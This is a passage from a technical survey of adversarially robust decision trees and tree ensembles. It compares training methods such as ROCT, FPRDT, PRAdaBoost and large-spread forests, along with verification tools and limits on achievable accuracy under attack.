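ROCT becomes harder to solve as the tree and the dataset grow. The number of constraints doubles with each level of depth and grows in proportion to the number of training points. In the MaxSAT version, it also grows in proportion to the number of features. Solving time can grow exponentially in every version. Vos and Verwer could prove trees optimal only up to depth 2 for most datasets and up to depth 4 for some. They recommend ROCT for datasets with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

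The wine dataset, with 6,497 points, was already difficult. At the two larger radii, the integer program without GROOT's starting tree reached 63.3% on the test data, equal to the share of the larger class, while GROOT reached about 66%.

ROCT also made it possible to measure how much accuracy greedy training loses. On the training data, GROOT's adversarial accuracy was usually within 5% of that of the best tree the MaxSAT solver found in two hours, and in the worst case was 87% of it. For the deeper trees, GROOT may be further from the optimum than these figures suggest, because the solver often could not prove that its own tree was optimal.

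*The Search for Optimal Robust Classification Trees* (Demirören, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, introduced RobTree, which searches directly through the possible trees and discards groups of them that cannot beat the best one found so far. At depth 2, ROCT's integer program failed to finish within 30 minutes on 21 of the same 24 combinations of dataset and radius, and its MaxSAT version failed to do so on six. RobTree solved all 24 in less than 12 minutes each. On the banknote data at ε = 0.09, it took 6 seconds, compared with 1,354 seconds for MaxSAT.

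GROOT found an optimal tree in only two of the 24 cases, but its trees had an average adversarial accuracy of 70.9% on the training data, close to the optimal trees' 73.3%. The XOR example is therefore a poor guide to how greedy training performs on these datasets.

Part of RobTree's speed comes from a proof that halves the number of thresholds it must consider. ROCT considers both ends of each point's interval, but Demirören shows that the upper ends are enough. Any other threshold can be moved down to the nearest upper end without allowing more points to reach both sides. In the three-point example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 still keeps A on the left and C on the right. RobTree currently works only for depth 2 and slows down with many features.

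Vos's dissertation also includes a way to improve a tree that takes less computation, by keeping the splits and optimising only the leaf labels. It allows attack regions that are not boxes.

### What no classifier can achieve

Even the best tree may have low adversarial accuracy because the attacker is too strong for any model. Vos and Verwer found a way to measure the highest adversarial accuracy any model can reach, without training one.

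If two points with different labels have overlapping boxes, the attacker can move both to the same place. A classifier assigns only one label there, so it can't be robust at both points. Under the l∞ norm, the boxes overlap whenever the points are at most 2ε apart.

Draw a line between every such pair. A matching is a set of lines that have no points in common. Every classifier makes at least one error for each line in a matching, and these errors all concern different points. If the largest matching has M lines and there are n points, then:

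adversarial accuracy ≤ 1 − M/n

For example, suppose there are positive points at 0.20 and 0.45, negative points at 0.30 and 0.90, and ε = 0.1. The negative point at 0.30 conflicts with both positive points, which gives two lines. Both lines share that point, so the largest matching has one line, and the limit is 75%. A classifier that gets the point at 0.30 wrong can still classify the other three correctly under attack.

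This always works with two classes. By Kőnig's theorem, the size of the largest matching equals the smallest number of points that must be removed to eliminate every conflict. A classifier can then label every remaining box correctly, so some classifier reaches the limit. Standard algorithms find the largest matching quickly.

However, that classifier may be very complicated, and it is built using the labels of the same points it is tested on. The limit also applies only to those points. A larger sample from the same source would usually contain more conflicts and have a lower limit.

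### Radii that were too large or too small

If ε is so small that there are no conflicts, the attacker doesn't restrict what an ideal classifier can achieve. As ε grows, the limit on accuracy under attack falls from 100% (provided that no two identical points have different labels) to the share of the larger class. Then no classifier can beat a constant prediction, so an experiment can't show which training method is better.

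Vos and Verwer found that the useful range of ε differs greatly between datasets. With all features scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is too large for a dataset of blood donors, where no model can do better than always predicting the larger class. The same radius causes no conflicts in a dataset about faults in printing cylinders. They criticise the arbitrary choice of attackers in earlier comparisons, including their own for GROOT.

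Their solution is to compute the limit first and choose radii at which it has fallen by 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the share of the larger class:

| Dataset | Share of larger class | Radii chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 76.2% | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Diabetes | 65.1% | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 |
| Banknotes | 55.5% | 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | 65.0% | 0.28, 0.39, 0.45 |
| Printing cylinders | 64.3% | 0.23, 0.28, 0.45 |

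In the table, the usual radius of 0.3 for breast cancer lies near the lower end of the useful range. But Chen and colleagues trained their diabetes ensemble with ε = 0.2, which may be too large, since three quarters of the possible advantage over a constant prediction is already lost at less than half that radius.

A radius can also be too large in practice even when the limit leaves room for improvement. At all three radii for diabetes, GROOT and every version of ROCT for which Vos and Verwer list individual scores reached 64.9% on the test data, almost exactly what a constant prediction would achieve. Andriushchenko and Hein had lowered the radius for this dataset to 0.05, but their boosted trees still had a robust error of 35.7%, slightly higher than the error of about 34.9% from always predicting the larger class, with or without an attack.

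## 2022: one robust tree learner, used alone and boosted

ROCT minimises the number of training points that an attacker can get misclassified, but its solvers can handle only small datasets and shallow trees. GROOT is fast, but a split that improves its score may increase that number. Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, combine ROCT's objective with a greedy search like GROOT's to train single trees, a method they call FPRDT (fast provably robust decision tree). They also boost these trees into an ensemble, PRAdaBoost, so one robust tree can be compared with up to a hundred from the same learner.

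### How FPRDT chooses a split

Like ROCT, FPRDT counts a training point as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label. For each training point i, FPRDT stores the number of wrong-label leaves the point can reach in a counter, Eᵢ. The tree starts as one leaf that predicts the more common class, so Eᵢ starts at 0 for points of that class and 1 for all others.

To decide whether to split a leaf p, the algorithm takes these steps:

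1. For each training point, subtract 1 from Eᵢ if p itself is a wrong leaf that the point can reach. If the result is still at least 1, the attacker can fool the tree at this point through another leaf, whatever happens to p.
2. Try every feature, every candidate threshold and all four ways of labelling the two new leaves. Each time, count the points that the attacker could get misclassified, including those found in step 1.
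3. Make the split with the lowest count if it is lower than the current tree's count. Otherwise, keep p as a leaf.
4. After a split, update the counters and repeat with the left child and then the right.

Let Kᵢₚ be 1 if the attacker can fool the tree at point i through a leaf other than p, and 0 if not. After the split, the point's robust 0-1 loss is:

max { wrong and reachable on the left, wrong and reachable on the right, Kᵢₚ }

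The first two terms are also 1 or 0. The third term is what Guo and colleagues mean by a trade-off between local and global optimisation. GROOT is local because it scores a split using only the points at that node, and ROCT is global. FPRDT changes one leaf at a time but accounts for the current labels of all the other leaves.

Suppose twelve training points can reach a leaf, eight positive and four negative. The attacker can also send three of the positive points to another leaf, which predicts negative. These three are "exposed" and the other five are safe. The leaf has two candidate splits, and no point is close enough to either for the attacker to move it across.

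| Split | One side | Other side | Gini impurity | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all 12 points | – | 0.444 | 7 |
| First | 3 negative, 1 safe positive | 1 negative, 4 safe and 3 exposed positive | 0.271 | 5 |
| Second | 4 negative, 3 exposed positive | 5 safe positive | 0.286 | 3 |

The first split is better by Gini impurity. FPRDT chooses the second because the three exposed points are errors either way, so putting them in a negative leaf adds no errors.

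This can be premature, because FPRDT finishes the left branch of a tree while the right branch is still a single leaf with a provisional label. A later split on the right might classify some exposed points correctly, but by then the left branch may misclassify them. The 0-1 loss is also a poor guide to splits that help only after further splits. On the XOR pattern with four equally large corners, splitting the root down the middle doesn't reduce the number of errors by itself, so the loss doesn't favour that split.

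Guo and colleagues use the 0-1 loss partly because, under attack, minimising a smoother substitute doesn't reliably minimise the 0-1 loss. They also prove that scores like GROOT's correspond to a lower bound on the robust squared loss. After each split, GROOT places a training point in one leaf, although the attacker may reach a worse one. The lower bound can therefore fall while the true loss rises. On some datasets, including a pair of Fashion-MNIST classes, the robust training error rose as GROOT added leaves. FPRDT's robust training error never rises as the tree grows, so the tree needs neither pruning nor TREANT's constraints.

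### How it reaches O(n log n)

For one feature, the candidate thresholds are each point's value and the two ends of its interval, at most 3n in total. Sorting them takes O(n log n) time. The algorithm then moves through them from left to right without recounting all the points at each threshold.

At any threshold, the points that are not already errors fall into three groups: always left, always right, and either side. With two classes, this gives six counts. A point moves from "always right" to "either side" when the threshold passes xᵢ − ε, and to "always left" when it passes xᵢ + ε. Each move changes only two counts. The number of errors for each of the four ways to label the two leaves is a sum of some of these counts, so it takes constant time to compute. For example, if the leaves have different labels, every point that can reach either side is an error.

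A squared or exponential loss would require fitting new leaf values at each threshold, which takes at least O(n) time. The O(n log n) figure is for one feature at one split, so the total time also grows with the number of features and splits.

### PRAdaBoost

PRAdaBoost follows AdaBoost, the classic boosting algorithm. Each tree returns +1 or −1, and the ensemble takes a weighted vote. All training points start with a weight of 1. In round t, FPRDT grows a tree that minimises the weighted robust error e_t, the share of the total weight on points where the attacker can fool the tree. The tree's voting weight is:

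α_t = ½ ln((1 − e_t) / e_t)

The algorithm then multiplies a point's weight by exp(α_t) if the attacker can fool the new tree at that point, and by exp(−α_t) otherwise. For example, if e_t is 0.2, α_t is 0.69, so the weights of vulnerable points double and those of the other points halve.

These weights come from the same tree-wise bound on the exponential loss that Andriushchenko and Hein minimise. Their 2019 method uses trees with real-valued leaves, while the trees here have only two possible outputs.

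Guo and colleagues prove that after T rounds:

share of training points at which the attacker can fool the ensemble ≤ exp(−2 Σ (½ − e_t)²)

The theorem assumes that every e_t is below ½, and the algorithm stops if a tree's error exceeds this. The proof uses the average weight of the training points, which is an upper bound on the robust training error. Each tree multiplies this average by 2√(e_t(1 − e_t)), which is less than 1 unless e_t is exactly ½. If each tree has a weighted robust error of 40%, the theorem limits the robust training error to at most 13.5% with 100 trees and about 1% with 230.

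But the assumption cannot hold indefinitely on most data. Boosting keeps shifting weight to pairs of points whose labels differ and whose boxes overlap, which pushes the weighted error towards ½. For example, if the matching limit of Vos and Verwer shows that no classifier can have a robust training error below 10%, the sum in the theorem cannot exceed ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. A hundred trees therefore can't all have weighted robust errors below 39%.

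### What "provably robust" means here

Guo and colleagues call a training method provably robust if it minimises the exact robust loss or an upper bound on it. For FPRDT, this means that every split lowers the exact number of training points that the attacker can make the tree misclassify. The term describes the training procedure and doesn't guarantee that the tree is the best possible one or that it will be robust on new data. Even a tree for which training found no useful split would qualify.

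GROOT is not provably robust by this definition. However, a trained GROOT tree is as easy to certify at a given input as an FPRDT tree, because the check does not depend on how the tree was trained.

PRAdaBoost's theorem likewise covers only the training set, so the ensemble needs a separate certificate for each new input. The tree-wise bound counts a tree's vote as right if the tree alone is robust at the input and as wrong otherwise, so it certifies the ensemble when the individually robust trees hold more than half of the total voting weight. Suppose three trees have weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and only the first can be fooled at some input. The bound is −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.1, which certifies the ensemble even though its most influential tree is vulnerable. If the bound is negative, the integer program is needed to determine whether the ensemble is robust.

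### Results on 18 datasets

Guo and colleagues tested the methods on 18 two-class datasets with 351 to 15,170 points and 4 to 3,072 features, using radii from 0.01 to 0.4. They report scaling the features from −1 to 1, so a given ε would cover half as much of the range as on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those in earlier papers.

The table shows adversarial accuracy in per cent, averaged over five rounds of five-fold cross-validation. A dash means that training did not finish within 12 hours. In the last row, it means that there is no average over all 18 datasets.

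| Dataset | ε | GROOT | TREANT | ROCT | FPRDT | Boosted trees, 2019 | PRAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 87.4 | 87.7 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 64.8 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Banknotes | 0.1 | 54.1 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Wine | 0.05 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| Spam email | 0.05 | 72.3 | – | 48.1 | 74.0 | 73.1 | 75.4 |
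| Human activity, 1 vs. 2 | 0.1 | 80.6 | – | 77.9 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.4 | 87.3 | – | 78.4 | 89.5 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplanes vs. dogs | 0.1 | 48.5 | – | 66.4 | 68.8 | – | 69.1 |
| Average of all 18 | | 72.3 | – | 73.4 | 78.0 | – | 79.2 |

FPRDT was significantly better than GROOT on 15 datasets and never significantly worse. The largest gaps were on the three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The significance tests treat 25 runs with overlapping training data as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty.

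The comparison with TREANT and ROCT is less fair. Guo and colleagues limited both methods to depth 4 because they are slow, but set no depth limit for FPRDT and GROOT. ROCT had 30 minutes per tree and started from a GROOT tree. Its low score on spam email probably reflects these limits, because with enough time it would find the best tree of its depth for the training data. TREANT finished on only five datasets, where FPRDT won three times, tied once and lost once. The paper reports 16 wins over TREANT, but 13 of them are datasets TREANT did not finish.

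Some of these scores are close to that of a constant prediction. On the wine data, always predicting the larger class gives 63.3%, and none of the methods does much better under attack.

PRAdaBoost and the 2019 boosted trees were similarly robust. On the 15 datasets where both finished, PRAdaBoost did better on six, tied on seven and did worse on two, and its average was 81.3%, compared with 80.3% for the 2019 method. It was also about ten times as fast. The 2019 method did not finish on any of the CIFAR-10 pairs, which have 3,072 features. FPRDT took about as long as GROOT and was faster than TREANT, ROCT and a single tree trained with the 2019 method.

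### One tree or a hundred

Boosting beat the single tree on 16 of the 18 datasets, but the average gain was only 1.2 percentage points. The gain exceeded 1.5 points on three datasets: human activity (5.6), MNIST 2 vs. 6 (4.8) and MNIST 3 vs. 8 (3.0). On the 15 datasets where the 2019 method finished, its boosted trees averaged 80.3% and a single FPRDT tree averaged 80.0%.

Żychowski, Perrault and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests*, repeated the comparison on 20 datasets, including all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The gap was again small:

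| | One FPRDT tree | PRAdaBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Average adversarial accuracy | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, ε = 0.3 | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Total running time, 20 datasets | 246 s | 6,972 s |

They also developed a method that evolves trees and attacks against each other in several separate populations. Its best single tree averaged 77.9%, slightly more than PRAdaBoost. Some of the advantage of boosting may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from having many trees.

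Without robust training, the ensembles were less robust than single trees. In Żychowski and colleagues' results, an ordinary tree had an average adversarial accuracy of 53.5%, while an ordinary random forest had 21.4%. Even forests of GROOT trees did slightly worse than single GROOT trees, at 70.5% against 71.8%.

Guo and colleagues report only adversarial accuracy, so FPRDT and PRAdaBoost are harder to compare on unmodified inputs. Żychowski and colleagues provide some indirect evidence with a measure called max regret. For each of 100,000 random perturbations of the dataset, they compared a model's accuracy with that of an ordinary tree fitted to the perturbed data, and took the largest shortfall. Max regret averaged 0.155 for FPRDT and 0.146 for PRAdaBoost, so boosting doesn't appear to gain its robustness by losing accuracy elsewhere.

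The difference in verification time is much larger, since the ensemble, unlike a single tree, may need an integer program for each test point. Gerlach and colleagues found that GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. They also had to verify a new model during development for every combination of settings they tried.

A person can read a single tree as a few rules only if it is shallow. Guo and colleagues write that FPRDT tends to produce shallow trees, and report that GROOT's were 1.81 times as deep on average. But their figures are hard to believe. They list ROCT's trees as 1.84 times as deep as FPRDT's, although ROCT could not go beyond depth 4. FPRDT's trees would then have an average depth of about 2.2 at most, and ordinary trees, listed at 0.88 times that depth, would average less than 2, even though they were grown on thousands of images without a depth limit.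 The paper therefore doesn't establish whether a person could read the trees behind its best results.

### Are robust ensembles easy to interpret?

Andriushchenko and Hein argue that their robust ensembles are "much easier to interpret" than certified neural networks, because anyone can inspect the rules directly. For example, they plot a histogram of the thresholds in their boosted trees for MNIST 2 vs. 6. Almost all thresholds in the robust model lie between 0.3 and 0.7, while many in the ordinary and adversarially trained models are close to 0 or 1.

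The histogram helps check that training worked. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly black (0) or white (1), and the attacker can change any pixel by up to 0.3. A black pixel can reach 0.3 and a white one 0.7, so neither can cross a threshold between those values. With a threshold at 0.05, the attacker could flip the test on any black pixel. A comparable plot of a neural network's weights would show much less about its robustness.

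But the histogram describes the whole model and doesn't explain why it classified a particular image as a 2. That prediction is the sum of one leaf value from each tree. With 150 trees of depth 4, the largest size allowed in training, it depends on up to 600 comparisons. The histogram doesn't show which pixels those comparisons involve or how much each leaf contributes.

Reading the trees one at a time may not help either. In the two-tree ensemble from the first section, the input (0.45, 0.70) is positive because x₂ = 0.70 keeps the total above zero whatever x₁ is. This can't be seen from either tree alone, since the first tree's output can still be negative at x₂ = 0.70 and the second tree doesn't test x₂ at all.

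Vos and Verwer point out that the number of decision regions in an ensemble grows exponentially with the number of trees. Ten stumps on ten different features divide the input space into 1,024 regions, and a hundred stumps on a hundred different features divide it into about 10³⁰. The number grows more slowly when trees share features, but eight features with ten thresholds each can still produce 214 million regions.

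*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to compute an explanation of one prediction. One kind of explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take, as x₂ does in the example. Checking whether a given set has this property is quick for a single tree but coNP-complete for an ensemble, even if each tree is no larger than some small fixed size. Finding the fewest features whose change could alter the prediction is also easy for one tree but NP-complete for an ensemble.

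Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of trees is fixed, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Their results concern only worst-case computing time, and a few very deep trees may still be hard for a person to follow.

Boosted stumps are an exception to this advice, and the interpretability claim holds best for them. Their score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. In the three-stump example, the point (0.5, 0.4) has a margin of 1.6, of which 1.1 comes from x₁ and 0.5 from x₂. To check whether some features guarantee a prediction, a program only has to add the lowest possible contribution of each remaining feature. For an image, a map of these contributions can show how much each pixel counted for or against the predicted class, even in a model with hundreds of stumps.

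## 2023 to 2026: ensembles restricted so that they can be verified quickly

The exact methods described so far accept any tree ensemble but cannot verify some ensembles in practice. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Stefano Calzavara, one of the researchers behind TREANT, and three colleagues in Venice identified a class of ensembles that is easy to verify and trained only models from that class. They call this approach verifiable learning.

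### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

The tree-wise bound is loose when the trees' worst leaves require contradictory values of the same feature. This happens in the two-tree ensemble from the first section, where the larger tree splits x₁ at 0.50 and the stump splits it at 0.40.

The Venice group excludes such conflicts by requiring the ensemble to be "large-spread", meaning that any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. The attacker can move a feature only within an interval of length 2ε, so that interval never contains thresholds from two trees. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close.

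This condition makes the tree-wise bound exact against an l∞ attacker:

1. The smallest change that sends an input to a given leaf moves a feature only where it has to cross one of that tree's thresholds.
2. No other tree has a threshold on that feature within the attacker's reach, so the change doesn't affect the other trees' outputs.
3. For the same reason, the changes needed for two different trees never involve the same feature, and the attacker can make both.
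4. The l∞ size of the combined change is the largest of the individual sizes, which is still at most ε.

A single change to the input can therefore send every tree to its own worst leaf, so the sum of the trees' separate minima is the true worst-case margin. If the stump's threshold moves from 0.40 to 0.25, the two thresholds on x₁ are 0.25 apart, more than the required 0.2. At the input (0.45, 0.70) with ε = 0.1, the stump always returns +0.6 and the larger tree can fall to −0.4, so the bound is 0.2, which is exact. With the original threshold, the bound was −0.7, although the true worst case was also 0.2.

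The condition becomes very restrictive at large radii. If features run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.6 apart, so at most two trees can split on the same feature. An ensemble of 100 trees would need at least 50 features. The method therefore suits small radii and data with many features.

### Checking a majority vote

The 2023 paper covers ensembles that classify by a majority vote of their trees. To fool an ensemble of m trees, where m is odd, an attacker must make at least (m + 1)/2 of them vote wrongly. For each tree, the verifier computes the smallest change to the input that makes that tree wrong. It then sorts these changes by size and combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest. If the combined change exceeds the radius, the ensemble is robust at that input.

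Suppose an ensemble has five trees, the radius is 0.05, and the three trees that are easiest to fool require changes of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Because these changes involve different features, their combined size is 0.04 in l∞, 0.054 in l₂ and 0.09 in l₁. Only the l∞ attacker can make all three changes within the radius.

Choosing the smallest changes first is optimal because all votes have equal weight. The check is exact in any l_p norm and takes O(N + m log m) time for an ensemble with N nodes in total.

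### Training by pruning and moving thresholds

The Venice group starts with an ordinary random forest that has several times as many trees as needed, and looks for a subset that satisfies the large-spread condition. Finding such a subset of a given size is NP-hard. The search also failed in their experiments because every pair of trees violated the condition. The trees repeatedly split on the same important features, often at the same thresholds.

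Their algorithm therefore changes the trees as well as selecting them. It begins with one random tree and repeatedly adds the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it lowers the smaller one and raises the larger one by a random amount. This can create new conflicts, so the algorithm repeats the step until none remain, and discards the new tree if it reaches a limit first. For larger ensembles, it can first divide the features into groups and train a separate set of trees on each group, since trees that share no features cannot conflict.

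The random shifts do not depend on the training labels, so they may reduce accuracy. The Venice group tested the method on the REWEMA malware dataset, the Webspam data and two pairs of image classes. The table shows the results, in per cent, for 101 trees of depth 6 at the largest radius tested. A range appears where the verifier left some points undecided.

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary → large-spread | Accuracy under attack, ordinary → large-spread |
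|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts vs. dresses | 0.015 | 96 → 92 | 50–52 → 89 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.015 | 99 → 99 | 62–72 → 94 |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98 → 88 | 78 → 88 |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94 → 85 | 81 → 82 |

On MNIST, the large-spread forest was much more robust and just as accurate. On REWEMA, the error rate without an attack rose from 2% to 12%. The large-spread forests for that dataset relied on different features, including categorical ones that small perturbations rarely affect. On Webspam, the forest lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point under attack, although it lost only three at the smallest radius.

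The comparison is with ordinary forests, so it doesn't show whether large-spread forests are as robust as forests trained against an attacker. The radii are also small. The 2019 papers used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, twenty times the largest value here.

The group's verification tool, CARVE, checked the large-spread forest on the whole MNIST test set in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. With a limit of one minute and 64 GB per image, SILVA, an existing exact verifier for l∞ attacks, took 14,448 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. With ten minutes per image, 166 remained undecided. The two tools verified different models, so the difference reflects the restriction on the model as well as the algorithm.

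Training usually took a few minutes at most. The slowest case, 101 trees on Webspam at the largest radius, took about half an hour.

### Boosted ensembles

Boosted trees return real numbers instead of votes, and this makes the attacker's choice harder. One leaf may lower the margin a lot but require a large change, while another requires little change and has a small effect. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, the Venice group, now with Claudio Lucchese, state the choice as an optimisation problem. The gain of a leaf is the amount by which the margin falls when the attacker sends the input there instead of to its original leaf. The attacker solves:

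maximise the total gain, choosing at most one leaf per tree, while the combined change stays within ε

The difficulty depends on the norm:

- Against an l∞ attacker, the limit on the combined change holds automatically once each leaf is within reach. The attacker takes the leaf with the highest gain in every tree, so the check takes time proportional to the number of nodes.
- Against an l₀ attacker, the problem is NP-hard. This norm is easy for stumps, but reaching a leaf of a deeper tree may require changes to several features. A table over trees and numbers of changed features solves it exactly, and the table is small because a realistic attacker changes few features.
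- Against l₁ and l₂ attackers, the problem is also NP-hard. The same table works if the distances are whole multiples of a small step. Otherwise, the verifier rounds distances down and the attacker's budget up, which keeps the result sound but may leave some robust points without a certificate.

Keeping thresholds apart does not make verification easier in the worst case for l₁ and l₂. The earlier hardness proof for stumps gives each stump its own feature, so the ensembles in that proof already satisfy the large-spread condition.

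Training is simpler than for forests. The group modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, so that once a tree has chosen a threshold for a feature, later trees can't use any threshold within 2ε of it for that feature. For an l₀ attacker, who can move a feature any distance, no two trees may share a feature. Later trees can partly compensate for this restriction because boosting fits them to the remaining errors.

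The table gives some of the results in per cent. A range again means that an exact verifier reached its time limit, here ten seconds per point.

| Dataset | Attacker | Accuracy, ordinary → large-spread | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l∞, 0.015 | 97 → 97 | 47–89 | 88 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l∞, 0.03 | 99 → 99 | 75–95 | 97 |
| Webspam | l∞, 0.0008 | 99 → 99 | 61–97 | 96 |
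| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l₀, 3 features | 99 → 99 | 23–65 | 96 |
| Webspam | l₀, 3 features | 99 → 96 | unknown | 79 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l₁, 0.15 | 97 → 96 | 72 | 66 |

The l∞ restriction did not measurably reduce accuracy. Its effect on robustness is unclear for Fashion-MNIST and Webspam, because the ordinary models' true figures could lie anywhere in their ranges. The clearest gain was on MNIST against the l₀ attacker. The large-spread model was less robust than the ordinary one against the strongest l₁ attacker on Fashion-MNIST.

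The group also compared verification times on 500 test points for large-spread ensembles and ordinary ensembles of the same size. At the largest l∞ radius, the time fell from 3,448 to 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST and from 2,142 to 4 seconds on Webspam. On MNIST there was no advantage, and at the smallest radius SILVA took 1 second while the new tool took 13.

A large spread would add little for Andriushchenko and Hein's robust two-class trees, whose tree-wise bound was already nearly exact. It matters more for ordinary boosted trees. The Venice group suggested combining their restriction with robust training but did not test the combination.

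### What exact verification costs without the restriction

In July 2025, Gerlach and colleagues measured how much computation exact verification takes for unrestricted ensembles on six datasets, which cover wines, radar signals, German credit applications, census incomes, malware and card fraud. They solved the integer program throughout with the open-source solver SCIP.

While searching for a suitable perturbation radius for each dataset, they measured how steeply verification time grew on random forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths of 3 to 9. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more hardly changed the radius, so a forest with a tenth of the trees could give a similar radius 10 to over 1,000 times faster. Depth mattered more, because on the larger datasets deeper forests were vulnerable to smaller perturbations.

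Each radius was chosen to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by about a tenth, but some forests lost much more or less. On the card fraud data, the radius was only 0.00015, yet the accuracy of the ordinary forest in the main comparison fell from 77% to 10%. On the census data, it fell by one percentage point.

The main comparison covered eight training methods. Verifying a model on a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and on each dataset the slowest model took about a hundred times as long as the fastest. Verification time was not correlated with training time across the methods, so a method that trains quickly may still take a long time overall when every model needs exact verification.

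Among the methods that produced robust models, slower training went with faster verification. Boosted stumps and TREANT forests were slow to train but relatively quick to verify, while GROOT forests and those trained with Chen and colleagues' score were the opposite. Gerlach and colleagues see no reason to expect a real trade-off, and differences in model size may explain part of the pattern.

They also write that nobody had designed a training method for low verification time, but the Venice group had designed large-spread ensembles for that purpose two years earlier.

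### Beyond the test points

All of these checks start from a given input, usually a test point, and cover only its immediate surroundings. The two-tree ensemble from the first section, with the stump's threshold back at 0.40, is small enough to show everything else. Its thresholds divide the input space into nine cells, and the score is constant in each:

| | x₁ below 0.40 | x₁ from 0.40 up to 0.50 | x₁ at 0.50 or above |
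|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at 0.65 or above | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| x₂ from 0.30 up to 0.65 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| x₂ below 0.30 | −1.1 | −0.2 | 1.1 |

At the test point (0.45, 0.70), the ensemble is robust for every l∞ radius up to 0.40. That certificate does not cover the bottom row, where a small change in x₁ can flip the prediction.

Since no useful classifier on real-valued features can be robust at every input, researchers have studied narrower properties of the whole input space.

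### Sensitivity to chosen features

A model is sensitive to a set of features if changing only those features can change its prediction. In the example, the score is −0.2 at (0.45, 0.20) and 1.1 at (0.55, 0.20), so the ensemble is sensitive to x₁. If x₁ were a loan applicant's age, these two applicants would differ only in age but get different decisions.

Certificates at test points can miss such a pair because it may lie far from every test point, or its two inputs may differ in age by much more than the radius. A proof that no such pair exists covers every possible input.

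Ahmad, Tayal, Gupta and Akshay studied this problem in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (ICLR 2025). *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier work proved the problem NP-hard and translated it into constraints on true-or-false variables, and that the resulting tool could find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles. Later researchers used an integer program to handle more than two classes and to look for pairs that resemble real data.

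A single pair doesn't show how common the problem is, so Naik and colleagues count the sensitive cells. Their program, XCount, counts a cell if the attacker can cross at most d thresholds on the chosen features and reach another cell whose score differs by more than a gap G.

With d = 1, G = 1 and x₁ as the chosen feature, the count includes four of the example's nine cells. Two are in the bottom row, with scores of −0.2 and 1.1. The other two are in the top row, with scores of 1.5 and 0.2. Both top-row scores are positive, so the count includes cells between which the prediction doesn't change. It also gives every cell the same weight, regardless of the cell's size or how many real inputs fall into it.

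XCount divides the problem according to the possible values of the chosen features. For each pair of values, it builds a diagram of the difference between the two scores and draws random samples from the cells where the difference is large enough. Some cells appear in several subproblems, so XCount removes duplicates before estimating the total. The user sets the allowed error and the confidence. In the experiments, the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

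Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, it solved 1,552 of them, more than twice as many as the best general-purpose counting program (721). XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. Where an exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

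They also used the counts to study regularisation on census data. Models trained with a stronger penalty on complexity had fewer sensitive cells, although their accuracy on the test set was about the same.

### Measuring the share of the input space

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) measures the size of the affected region instead of counting cells. Its program, BoxQTE, computes the share of inputs for which changing a sensitive attribute, such as age or gender, never changes the prediction. In the example, changing x₁ can flip the prediction anywhere in the bottom row. If both features run from 0 to 1, this row covers 30% of the input space, so the unaffected share is 70%.

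The user can set a tolerance that lets the other numerical features also vary slightly, so the comparison includes people who are similar but not identical. The user can also set a confidence threshold, which excludes inputs on which the model is unsure. Without one, any model whose decision boundary depends on a continuous feature would violate the property when there is a tolerance. With no sensitive attributes, the same program measures robustness across the whole input space.

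Like the clique method, BoxQTE works with the boxes where leaves of different trees overlap. A logic solver searches for pairs of these boxes that have different predictions and are close enough to violate the property. BoxQTE then computes which part of each box can be moved into a box with the other prediction, and adds up the sizes of these parts.

The user can stop the calculation at any time and still get a lower and an upper bound on the measure. Suppose the program has checked boxes covering 70% of the relevant inputs and found violations in 5% of the relevant inputs. The measure is 65% if the remaining 30% all violate the property, and 95% if none of them do. The program starts with the largest boxes, so the bounds narrow quickly.

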